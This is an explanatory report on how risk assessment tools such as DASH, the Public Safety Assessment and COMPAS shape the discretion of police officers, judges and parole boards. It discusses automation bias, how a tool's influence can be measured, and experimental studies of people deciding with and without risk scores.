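# How risk assessment tools affect the autonomy of police and criminal justice decision-makers

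## What risk assessment tools are and who uses them

A risk assessment tool is a checklist, formula or statistical model that uses recorded facts about a person or case to estimate the risk of future harm, reoffending or failure to appear in court. Police officers use these tools to judge how much danger a victim of domestic abuse faces. Judges consult them when deciding whether a defendant can await trial at home. Probation officers consult them when deciding how closely to supervise someone, and parole boards when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Agencies usually sort the number a tool produces, called its score, into risk bands such as low, medium and high, and often attach a recommendation to each band, such as release without bail.

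In the United States, close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a tool for decisions about release before trial, according to a 2019 survey cited in the *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR). APPR helps American courts adopt one of these tools. Police forces across England and Wales use risk checklists, and the prison and probation services there screen every offender.

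### One case, from the first call to release

The case below is invented. It combines tools from England and Wales with tools from the United States because neither jurisdiction uses all of them. Much of the English detail comes from *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey which warns that some of the tools it covers may no longer be in use.

When a woman in England or Wales calls the police about her partner, they first prioritise the incident with THRIVE, a manual framework that covers threat, harm and the victim's vulnerability, among other things. The officers who attend then assess the danger to her. More than half of forces still do this with DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence checklist, according to a BBC freedom of information request cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers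 ‘snapshot’ of risks*. Officers tick "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each question. Enough "yes" answers make the case high risk and trigger a referral for extra support, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). Officers can also refer a case on their own judgement or because the abuse is escalating, whatever the count, according to *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, a statement by SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop the form.

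The layout of a form can affect the result. The police complaints watchdog, investigating the murder of a woman whom police had not assessed as high risk, concluded that the "don't know" box made officers less likely to establish a "yes", and so less likely to reach the number of "yes" answers needed for a high-risk rating. Reuters also cites a study of 350,000 incidents at one British force, in which DASH assessments wrongly put 96.3% of high-risk victims in the standard or medium band. SafeLives' chief executive blames police officers' values and behaviour rather than the form, and the two are hard to separate by studying completed forms. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, now recommends a different tool, DARA, which relies more on open questions. In a pilot, the share of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert rose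 by 38%, according to the College's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*.

Some American police officers ask domestic violence victims the 11 questions of the Lethality Assessment Protocol. The answers indicate whether the victim is at risk of being killed by her partner. Officers tell her the result and, depending on her answers, connect her to support services at once. In Colorado, 44 of more than 240 law enforcement agencies use the protocol, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Advocates push for a statewide protocol for domestic violence victims* (2026).

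After police arrest a suspect and take him into custody, the next decision is whether to charge him. In England the police sometimes decide this themselves, but more often a prosecutor does, and in 2022 prosecutors had no algorithmic tool to help them. Durham Constabulary, unusually, gave its officers a machine-learning model called HART. A medium-risk result could make a suspect eligible for a four-month programme instead of prosecution.

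At a bail hearing in the United States, the judge may have a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Court or pretrial services staff prepare the report from the defendant's criminal and court records. It gives separate scores for the chance that the defendant will miss court and the chance that police will arrest them again before trial, and it may include a warning flag for violence. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide. Many counties in other states also use it.

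When a defendant is convicted, an English court can ask the probation service for a report before sentencing. The report includes the Offender Group Reconviction Score, which uses age, gender and criminal history to estimate the chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. It also includes an estimate of the chance of a seriously harmful offence within two years, and a screening for risk of serious harm. Some American judges see a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product.

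In English prisons, software suggests a prisoner's security category, which staff review and can change. If the sentence is 12 months or longer, prison or probation staff also complete a full OASys assessment, which combines the prisoner's history with things that can change, such as work and drug use. Parole board members in Pennsylvania have been able to consult a machine-learning forecast when deciding whether to release a prisoner.

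### How a score is made

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a small tool. The one below is invented, though its items resemble some of the PSA's.

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge already pending | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 1 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 2 |

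| Total points | Band | Arrested again before trial, per 100 past defendants | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | 10 | Release without conditions |
| 3–5 | Medium | 22 | Release with monthly check-ins |
| 6–8 | High | 35 | Release with weekly check-ins |

The man is 21 (2 points), was awaiting trial on another charge (3), has no convictions (0) and missed one court date last year (1). His six points put him in the high band, and the recommendation is weekly check-ins. Of every 100 past defendants in that band, 65 were not arrested again and 35 were. The tables don't show which group he resembles.

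An analyst uses old cases to calculate the arrest rates and set the points, giving more points to facts that were more often associated with another arrest. People then decide, based on those rates, where each risk band starts and what to recommend for it. A committee could equally start the high band at seven points, in which case the man would be medium risk with monthly check-ins, even though his facts and total would be the same.

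The PSA follows this pattern on a larger scale. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial readiness*, its developers began in 2013 with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions but could use only about half of them. The other cases had incomplete data or involved people who had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss court. The tool is therefore based on the records of people whom courts had released. Stanford Law School (2019) reports that the developers derived the weights from logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, and then rounded them, partly to make scoring easier.

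Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full points tables, so anyone can score the same man. A pending charge and one recent missed court date give him 3 of 7 possible points for failure to appear, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. He has 6 of 13 possible points for new arrest, which also convert to a 4. If his current charge counts as violent, he has 3 of the 4 points needed for the violence flag, and he would have the fourth if he were 20.

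Staff have little room for interpretation when they enter the facts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits them to official records. If a defendant says that he missed court because he was in hospital, the missed date still counts towards the score. Staff can pass the explanation on to the judge, who may therefore know something relevant that did not affect the score.

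### Where policy enters

The PSA produces scores but does not recommend what to do with them. Each jurisdiction writes a grid, called the release conditions matrix, that links pairs of scores to levels of supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises that a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others draw it up. The team has to consider state law and what supervision the county can afford. It may also add exceptions, because someone with no criminal record who is charged with extreme violence will score very low. The guide leaves detention out of the grid because the law determines who is eligible for detention.

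The same scores can therefore put a person on different levels in different jurisdictions. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts the man, who scored 4 on both scales, on the middle of three release levels, with check-ins at least twice a month. A City of New Orleans matrix puts him on the fourth of five risk levels, and a violence flag would raise him to the fifth.

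The Boone County sheet also explains what each score means. People who score 4 for new arrest are 78% likely to stay arrest-free, and those who score 6, the worst score, are 70% likely to. A judge who reads "6 out of 6" may well imagine a higher risk than that. The wording is also a policy choice. APPR now tells courts to express scores as a likelihood of success. The formula sheet in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), from the tool's original developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, used the same points but described higher scores as greater risk.

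### Checklists, points and machine learning

DASH and the Lethality Assessment Protocol are checklists. An officer asks set questions, and the answers and the officer's judgement together determine the response. Points-based tools such as the PSA give some facts more weight than others, usually based on past data. COMPAS is probably points-based too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts and parole, reports that COMPAS's owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, but that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Courts and probation services in many countries use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, whose structure researchers based on theory and earlier studies.

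In machine learning, a computer tries many possible formulas on past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. The result can capture combinations of facts that a simple sum would miss, but it is harder to explain to a judge or a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools in use still rely on older statistical methods. In the mainly American literature they reviewed, they could identify only one machine-learning system in use, the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They also find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better. One possible reason is that the inputs are few and simple, mostly age and criminal record, so a complex model may have few hidden patterns to find.

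Reviews usually report accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court or was arrested again had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did neither. Coin-tossing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. At 0.70, a tool ranks about seven pairs in ten correctly, which is useful but leaves a lot of error in individual cases. The percentage of correct predictions would be a worse measure, because where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95%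 of the time. But the AUC measures only ranking, so a tool can score well on it and still overstate everybody's risk. To detect that, researchers have to compare predicted rates with actual ones (calibration), and few studies report the comparison.

### Tools for places and tools for leads

Some police software scores places instead of people. The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes how American police departments have used PredPol and HunchLab, which estimate where crime is most likely, to decide where to send patrols. In Britain, Kent Police and London's Metropolitan Police also tried PredPol.

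Intelligence tools give police leads, alerts or summaries about people, places or events, rather than a score for one decision. For example, the New York Police Department's Patternizr searches crime reports for offences that may be connected, and a detective decides whether to pursue the link. The categories can overlap. The Metropolitan Police described its gangs violence matrix as an intelligence tool, but the matrix also graded every person listed red, amber or green, both for the harm they might do and the harm they might suffer.

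Intelligence tools are harder to study than the PSA. A judge receives a PSA report before a known hearing, so a researcher can later compare the scores with the decision. A lead from an intelligence tool may affect whom an officer stops or which file a detective opens first, but often nobody records whether they would have done the same without it.

### Who has the last word

Agencies that use these tools almost always state that the output is advice and that a person decides. In Boone County, judges "continue to make all decisions regarding detention, release, and conditions". A California Courts leaflet on the PSA says a judge will always make the final decision. The National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025) says British officers always use DASH and DARA alongside professional judgement and their own observation of the scene.

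Such statements describe discretion, the range of choices that law and organisation leave open to a decision-maker. Autonomy also requires that the judge or officer can really reach their own judgement, act on it and answer for it. According to the description of the *PSA Scoring App*, the software that calculates the PSA also applies the local matrix and prepares the report. A judge can therefore have the scores and suggested conditions before hearing from either side. She is free to depart from them. She might adopt them without much thought, do what she would have done anyway, or notice something in the record that improves her decision. All of these are compatible with the rule that a human decides.

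## What it means for a tool to override or empower a decision-maker

The claim that a risk assessment tool preserves an official's autonomy may mean that she still has the formal authority to decide, that she is free from undue influence, or that she has the knowledge and skill to reach a good judgement and defend it. A police force that points to the officer's signature on the form is talking about authority, while a defence lawyer who says the officer rubber-stamped the score is talking about influence, so both can be right. The word "discretion" is also used in different ways. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) compared how lawyers and other scholars use it and found that it has many sides.

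### One decision in a custody suite

In this invented case, an English custody sergeant has to decide at four in the morning whether to bail a man charged with assaulting his partner or hold him until the court opens. He is calm and polite and has a job, and she is inclined to bail him on condition that he stays away from the flat.

A police officer is deciding whether to hold a man or bail him. Her force's risk assessment tool puts him in the high band and recommends holding him. Below the score, the screen lists two occasions on which he broke bail conditions, both from a neighbouring force's records, which she would not have had time to search. She can hold him by clicking a button, but to bail him she must write out her reasons and ring an inspector. Three more people are waiting, and she holds him.

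Her formal authority is intact, because English law gives the decision to the custody officer, the recommendation is not binding, and the decision is recorded in her name. Her capacity to judge has grown, because she knows about the broken conditions and can cite them if the man's solicitor challenges her in the morning. But she is more exposed to undue influence than she would be without the tool. The force has made rejecting the recommendation more work than accepting it, and she can guess that she will be blamed if she bails a "high risk" man and he attacks his partner again.

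Influence can be legitimate. An officer who changes her mind after learning about two broken bail conditions is doing her job. Influence becomes undue when it comes from something other than reasons she can weigh, such as a default setting, a shortage of time, fear of blame or a vague belief that the computer must know best. The sergeant may have held the man because of his record or because she didn't want to ring the inspector. The custody record would look the same in either case, and she may not be sure which reason led to her decision.

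The design affects how much the tool informs her and how much it pressures her. If the screen had shown only the word "high", she would have felt the same pressure but learned very little. If the force had required written reasons for holding him as well as for bailing him, the pressure would have been more balanced between the two decisions.

Officials are also subject to influence when they decide without a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges claimed to consider many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A risk score could therefore give a judge more autonomy if it reduced the prosecutor's influence on her.

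A tool that adds to an officer's capacity in one case may also reduce it over a career. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh (2019) forecasts that officers will lose some core skills as machines take over the tasks that exercise them. This would matter legally in the United States, where courts applying the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, defer to police partly because they presume that officers have specialised skill. That presumption would be harder to defend if software did the skilled part.

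### Where the discretion goes

Before computers, researchers who studied front-line officials tended to worry that these officials had too much discretion. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion over how they treat them. They have too little time for all their cases, and the rules never quite fit, so they develop routines for coping. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become public policy. For example, if the officers at one station usually let off speeding drivers who apologise, that practice is effectively the station's speeding policy, even if it isn't in the statute.

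*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers ended this arrangement in two areas of Dutch government. Student grants officers used to know their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They could also award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, at first for jobs such as storing records and printing decisions. But to automate one step it had to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed.

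Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level" bureaucracy. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the official no longer even presses a button. Dutch police officers used to stop speeding drivers and decide whether a warning was enough, and a prosecutor could later reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After the law changed in 1990, cameras and computers fined most speeding drivers without any human involvement. The fine depended on the speed, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

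According to the curtailment theory, technology reduces or removes the discretion of front-line staff. Bovens and Zouridis saw some benefit in this loss, because a computer cannot see a student arrive by car and refuse them a grant for it, as one head of department had done. Peeters and Schuilenburg (2018), in *Machine justice*, are more pessimistic and apply the theory to policing and sentencing. They see an algorithm as a bureaucratic procedure in digital form, which replaces individual judgement with classification. However, their evidence is existing literature about the tools, and testing the theory requires evidence of what officers and judges do with them.

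Courts also seem likely to differ from a grants office. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and left open whether policing would change in the same way. They expected software to take over most easily where the law has an "if this, then that" structure, as speeding fines do, and less easily where the law lists interests for an official to weigh. Judges typically weigh such interests at a bail hearing, but a release conditions matrix turns some of that weighing into an if-then rule: if the PSA scores are 4 and 4, then check-ins are twice a month. Curtailment is most plausible where somebody has rewritten the decision in this form.

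Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, contrasts the curtailment theory with an enablement theory, in which technology gives front-line workers and citizens additional resources for action. The two broken bail conditions were such a resource for the custody sergeant. On this theory, people can also use a risk score to get a decision they believe in. A probation officer might use a high score to argue for a scarce place on a treatment programme, and a defence lawyer might use a low one to argue for release.

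Discretion may also move to somebody else. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to Dutch agencies and found that software developers and data analysts had considerable freedom. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building devised changes to the system. They had no formal decision-making power, and managers had to approve each proposal, but in practice the developers steered much of the software's development. Software also selected the cases that people saw. Tax computers settled about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and officials could use their judgement only on the rest. Ministers and senior managers formally remained in charge throughout.

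Zouridis and colleagues see some of the same trends in policing and the courts, but make no general claims about either. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, report that a predictive policing system in Berlin shapes officers' professional assessments and centralises control, although police in Amsterdam have used comparable software more loosely. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin describe discretion moving to less visible places in American police departments and courts.

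With a risk assessment tool, discretion passes fairly clearly to the analyst and committee who set the points and bands, and to the manager who decides that an officer must ring an inspector before departing from the recommendation. The custody sergeant will have to answer for her bail decision in the morning, but the manager whose rule made bail harder to grant will probably not have to answer for that rule.

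Front-line officers keep some discretion, but it becomes harder to see. Zouridis and colleagues describe officials who manipulated the information they entered to get the outcome they wanted, and cite Dutch research from 2007 concluding that automated systems conceal discretion rather than move it. The room for this hidden discretion depends on the form. Staff who score the PSA have little, while a police officer filling in DASH has more because she decides how to record a hesitant answer.

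### When to depart from the formula

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known account of when a person should overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, however good its record, because broken legs are too rare for it to include, the injury is easy to check, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious.

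The broken-leg example justifies few exceptions. Meehl thought formulas generally predicted at least as well as experts, and most reasons for making an exception are much weaker than a broken leg. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner "seems sorry" has a good reason to depart from the score only if prisoners who seem sorry to her reoffend less. If she makes an exception in every third case, she is probably losing much of the formula's accuracy.

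Some psychologists objected to formulas altogether. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he may differ from the others in ways that matter. His argument is a fair warning against treating a score as a fact about a person, but it does not help an official identify the exceptions. An official who relies on her own experience is also generalizing from what happened to other people.

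Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a more exact way to think about exceptions. They divide what a judge or a tool can use into recorded facts, such as age and criminal history (X), informative facts that are missing from the tool's data (U), and noise (ε), which is whatever affects a judgement while saying little or nothing about the risk. A tool's prediction depends only on the recorded facts, while a person's depends on all three:

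tool's prediction = f(X)

person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The letters f and g stand for how each turns information into a forecast. In the custody case, X includes the man's broken bail conditions. U might be a threat an officer heard him make in the van. His good manners and the sergeant's tiredness are probably noise.

Ideally, the tool handles X the same way every time and the person contributes U, but U and noise occur together and look alike. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as U and demeanour as noise, yet a judge who watches a defendant hang his head has to decide which of the two she is seeing. A broken leg is a case of U that nobody could mistake for noise.

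An official has a stronger case for an override if she can name the fact behind it, show that the score does not already reflect that fact, and explain why it changes the risk. A judge can do all three if she knows that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. But if she goes above the score because a defendant is only 19, she is counting his age twice, since the PSA already gives points for youth.

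A judge can also believe a risk score completely and still not do what it suggests, because sentencing judges consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, make the same point about child welfare staff, who can trust a tool's estimate of risk and still reasonably decide that something else matters more in a particular case.

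A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study whether officials can spot a wrong risk score. Hotline staff there decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect and maltreatment. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, but the fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them. They had heard the call and could look up administrative records, so they had some information the tool lacked and could check the data it used. Most of the errors were small, and a police custody sergeant may have less information. Still, the study is evidence that people with their own sources of information can catch some of a tool's mistakes.

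Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission and omission. An officer makes an error of commission by detaining a man on a "high risk" rating despite clear signs that the record belongs to somebody else. An error of omission would be doing nothing about a victim's account of being strangled because the software raised no alert.

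The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is disregarding a machine's output even when it is known to be more accurate than one's own judgement. People often develop it after seeing the machine make a mistake. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in places such as aircraft cockpits and hospitals, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where every method is sometimes wrong. Predicting whether a defendant will come back to court is forecasting, so judges may not respond to a tool's output as pilots do.

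The same person can follow a tool in some cases and override it in others. Selective adherence means following the tool when it confirms what one already thinks, or for some groups of people and not others. For example, a judge might accept high scores for most young men but find reasons to doubt them when the defendant reminds him of his own son. If he follows the tool in 70% of cases overall, he could appear to show healthy independence, even though his doubts depend on whom the defendant resembles.

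In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials about how they used such tools. Most combined the output with their own judgement, a smaller group ignored it, and few deferred to it. That is encouraging, but interviews are a weak test of deference because people may not notice it in themselves or want to admit it.

### Counting the decisions a tool changes

How much a tool matters depends on its influence, which is the share of cases in which an official's decision differs from the one they would have made without it. Agencies can usually work out the agreement rate, which is how often officials reach the same answer as the tool. A high agreement rate doesn't show that the tool is making the decisions. Spanish police accept about 95% of the ratings from VioGén, their domestic violence tool, but they might have given most of those ratings without it.

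Take two invented police forces that use the same tool and have the same agreement rate.

| Out of 100 decisions | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the tool | 95 | 95 |
| Would have matched it if officers had not seen the output | 90 | 60 |
| Fewest decisions the tool can have changed | 5 | 35 |
| Most decisions the tool can have changed | 15 | 45 |

In Force A, officers would have matched the tool in 90 cases without seeing its output and actually matched it in 95, so it changed at least five decisions. In Force B it changed at least 35. An inspector who looked only at the agreement rate would think the tool had the same effect in both places.

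The figures of 5 and 35 are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that in Force A the tool brought eight decisions into line with its output and pushed three out of line. An officer might have moved away from the tool's rating because she disliked being told what to do, or because a medium rating made her look harder and she found something worse. The number of matches would rise by five, but eleven decisions would have changed.

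The number of changed decisions also has a maximum. A decision that would have matched the tool anyway, and did match it, has not changed. The changed decisions in Force A must therefore be among the 10 that would not have matched without the tool and the 5 that did not match with it, so there are at most 15. For Force B, the maximum is 40 plus 5, or 45.

The 90 and the 60 are hard to find because nobody can watch an officer decide the same case afresh both with and without the tool. Researchers can ask officers to write down their own view before they see the score, but officers who have committed themselves in writing may be less willing to change their minds. Researchers can also show the score in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this comparison between aided and unaided decisions as the way to measure a tool's effect. It can show the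 net difference of 5 or 35, but not the changes that cancel out. Officers who have used the tool for years may also have learned to make similar judgments, in which case they will match it more often even when they can't see the score.

Officers who adjust the inputs complicate the count further. If an officer fills in a checklist to get the rating she has already chosen, she agrees with the tool every time, but it has no influence on her.

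Even an exact count of changed decisions would not show whether the changes were improvements. Suppose Force B's decisions are all yes or no, and the tool changed exactly 35 in every hundred, each time to match its own output. If the tool was right in 25 of those 35, the force makes 15 more correct decisions per hundred than it would have without the tool. If the tool was right in only 10, the force makes 15 fewer. The agreement rate is 95% and the influence is 35% in both scenarios.

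To tell the two versions apart, a researcher has to know which decisions were correct, and this often can't be learned from the records. If a judge keeps a man in jail, nobody finds out whether the man would have come back to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. A researcher can assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but the judge may have jailed him because of something not in the data. They also describe an omitted payoff problem, which arises when a judge has some aim besides preventing reoffending. Her decision may then have been sound even though it looks like a bad forecast.

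A large influence also doesn't prove that Force B's officers stopped using their own judgement. Most of them may have changed their minds because the screen showed them something like the two broken bail conditions, in which case the tool made them better able to judge. In Force A, all five officers who changed their decisions might have done so to avoid ringing the inspector.

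## Experiments with hypothetical and past cases

In an experiment, researchers can measure a score's influence by giving people the same cases with and without it.

Some researchers ask each participant for an answer, show the tool's output and then ask again, so they can see who changed their mind. Others randomly divide participants into two groups, show the score to only one and compare the groups' answers, which gives the net difference but not the individual changes. Many experiments use real past cases because the records show what the person in each case went on to do, so researchers can check whether the tool improved participants' predictions.

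Most of the participants have been members of the public whom researchers recruited online. A few studies have tested police officers or judges.

### Predictions by members of the public

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 participants from an American online pool of people who had reported serving on a jury. Each read short descriptions of the age, sex, charge and criminal record of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose cases dated from 2013 and 2014. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, then saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. The researchers had built the program to stand in for COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and told participants it was right 68% of the time.

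Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, switching to the program's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Their agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. As in the invented Force A, people would have agreed with the tool most of the time without seeing its output. When they initially disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer about three times in four. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still below the program's.

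Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. Twice as many answers moved in that direction as in the other. But participants initially predicted new crimes more often than the program did, so they had more answers that could move that way. They initially disagreed with 1,149 of its "no new crime" predictions and only 309 of its "new crime" predictions. The advice reduced the first set of disagreements by a net 18% and the second by a net 26%, so by this measure predictions of a new crime had more effect.

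The program may also have affected people who kept their answers. Participants reported about one point more confidence, on a seven-point scale, when the program had agreed with their first prediction. Some of that difference may reflect easy cases, in which people are confident and also tend to agree with the program. If the program's agreement caused the rest, a tool can make an official more confident in a decision without changing it, and this effect would not appear in the agreement rate or in a count of changed decisions.

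In later versions of the experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. Neither this nor paying them for correct predictions had a discernible effect on how often they took the advice, but paying them to agree with the program did. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. The participants who were paid to agree were in a similar position to the custody sergeant who had to ring an inspector before she could reject a recommendation. An organisation can get people to follow a tool by rewarding them for it, whether or not they find it convincing.

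In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and split them into separate groups. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. One group also saw a risk score. The defendants came from American court records for arrests between 1990 and 2009. Courts had released all of them before trial, so the researchers knew who had missed court or been arrested again.

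They marked every estimate with a formula that rewards people for stating what they really believe:

accuracy score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 80% scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, if the defendant then missed court, and 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, if he neither missed court nor was arrested.

| Who made the estimate | Average accuracy score | False positive rate |
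|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants who caused no trouble but whom the estimate, with a 50% cut-off, had marked as likely to. On both measures, people did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone.

None of the three did very well. Answering 50% for every defendant would have scored 0.75, almost the same as the people without the tool. In the full set of records, about 30% of defendants missed court or were arrested. If the same was true of the defendants in the experiment, answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the people who had the tool.

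The comparison with the tool is also rather unfair to the participants. They saw only the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender. They had no case file to check, and no defendant could tell them that he had missed court because he was in hospital. They therefore couldn't find what Meehl called a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies departing from a prediction. A judge with a defendant in front of her may learn such a fact. The best the participants could do was copy the score, and the few who said they had followed it completely did earn the highest marks.

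Green and Chen measured how much weight people gave the score by comparing how far it moved them with how far it could have moved them:

weight on the score = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people without the tool, t is the average from people with it, and r is the tool's estimate. If the average is 40% without the tool and 52% with it, and the tool's estimate is 60%, the weight is 12/20, or 0.6. The average weight in the experiment was 0.61, so people typically moved more than halfway to the tool's estimate.

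This figure is much larger than the 7.6% in the Florida experiment, but the two measure different things. A person can raise a risk estimate from 30% to 40% without changing a yes-or-no answer. Green and Chen's participants also saw the score before giving any answer of their own, as a judge with a PSA report usually does.

When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, they gave it more weight for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both. The gap is small in practice. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and the statistical evidence for that difference is borderline.

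Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%). Race did not explain these departures once Green and Chen controlled for criminal record and other facts. Participants tended to go above the score when a defendant had many earlier arrests or had missed court before, and Black defendants in the records had more of both. The tool had already counted those facts, so participants were counting them twice. Even so, the tool reduced false positives for both groups, achieving a similar proportion of the possible improvement for each.

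A legal right to override a score is more useful if people can tell when the score is wrong, but these participants couldn't. Those who were most confident in their own estimates tended to be the least accurate, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw. However, they had little to learn from, since they saw 25 cases and got no feedback. They were better at judging how much the score had influenced them.

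### When a score changes how much risk matters

A bail decision involves a forecast and a value judgement. The judge estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, then decides whether that risk justifies the harm of jailing him, which may include the loss of his job. Supporters of risk assessment tools usually assume that a score improves the forecast and leaves the value judgement to the judge, an assumption that Green and Chen (2021) tested in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

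It is hard to test whether risk scores change how dangerous judges think defendants are or how much danger judges will accept, because both kinds of change can produce the same decision. A judge who detains more people after seeing their scores may now think they are more dangerous, or she may have become less willing to accept the same danger. Either change could explain the results of an earlier experiment that Green and Chen mention, in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk assessment.

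In May 2020 the researchers recruited 1,040 people on Mechanical Turk for an experiment on bail. About three-quarters decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants each, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 defendants each. In both groups, some people saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation, and others did not. The researchers gave the two tasks to different people because asking those making decisions to estimate the risk as well would make them think about risk, even if they had seen no score.

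For each defendant, the researchers took the average estimate as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They matched decision-makers who saw the score with estimators who also saw it, and decision-makers who did not see it with estimators who did not. They could then test whether people who perceived the same risk made the same decision.

Their results give two equations, in which R is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is 3:

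without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60R

with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87R

The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. What matters most is the figure in front of R, which gives the strength of the response to risk. Without the score, each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82. With the score, it multiplied them by 2.39. Converted back into percentages, the equations give these chances of detention:

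| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 45% | 49% | 51% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

Decision-makers who had seen a score were therefore more likely to jail a defendant they saw as a 60% risk, and more likely to release one they saw as a 30% risk, than those who perceived the same risk without seeing a score. They gave more weight to risk and less to everything else about the defendant.

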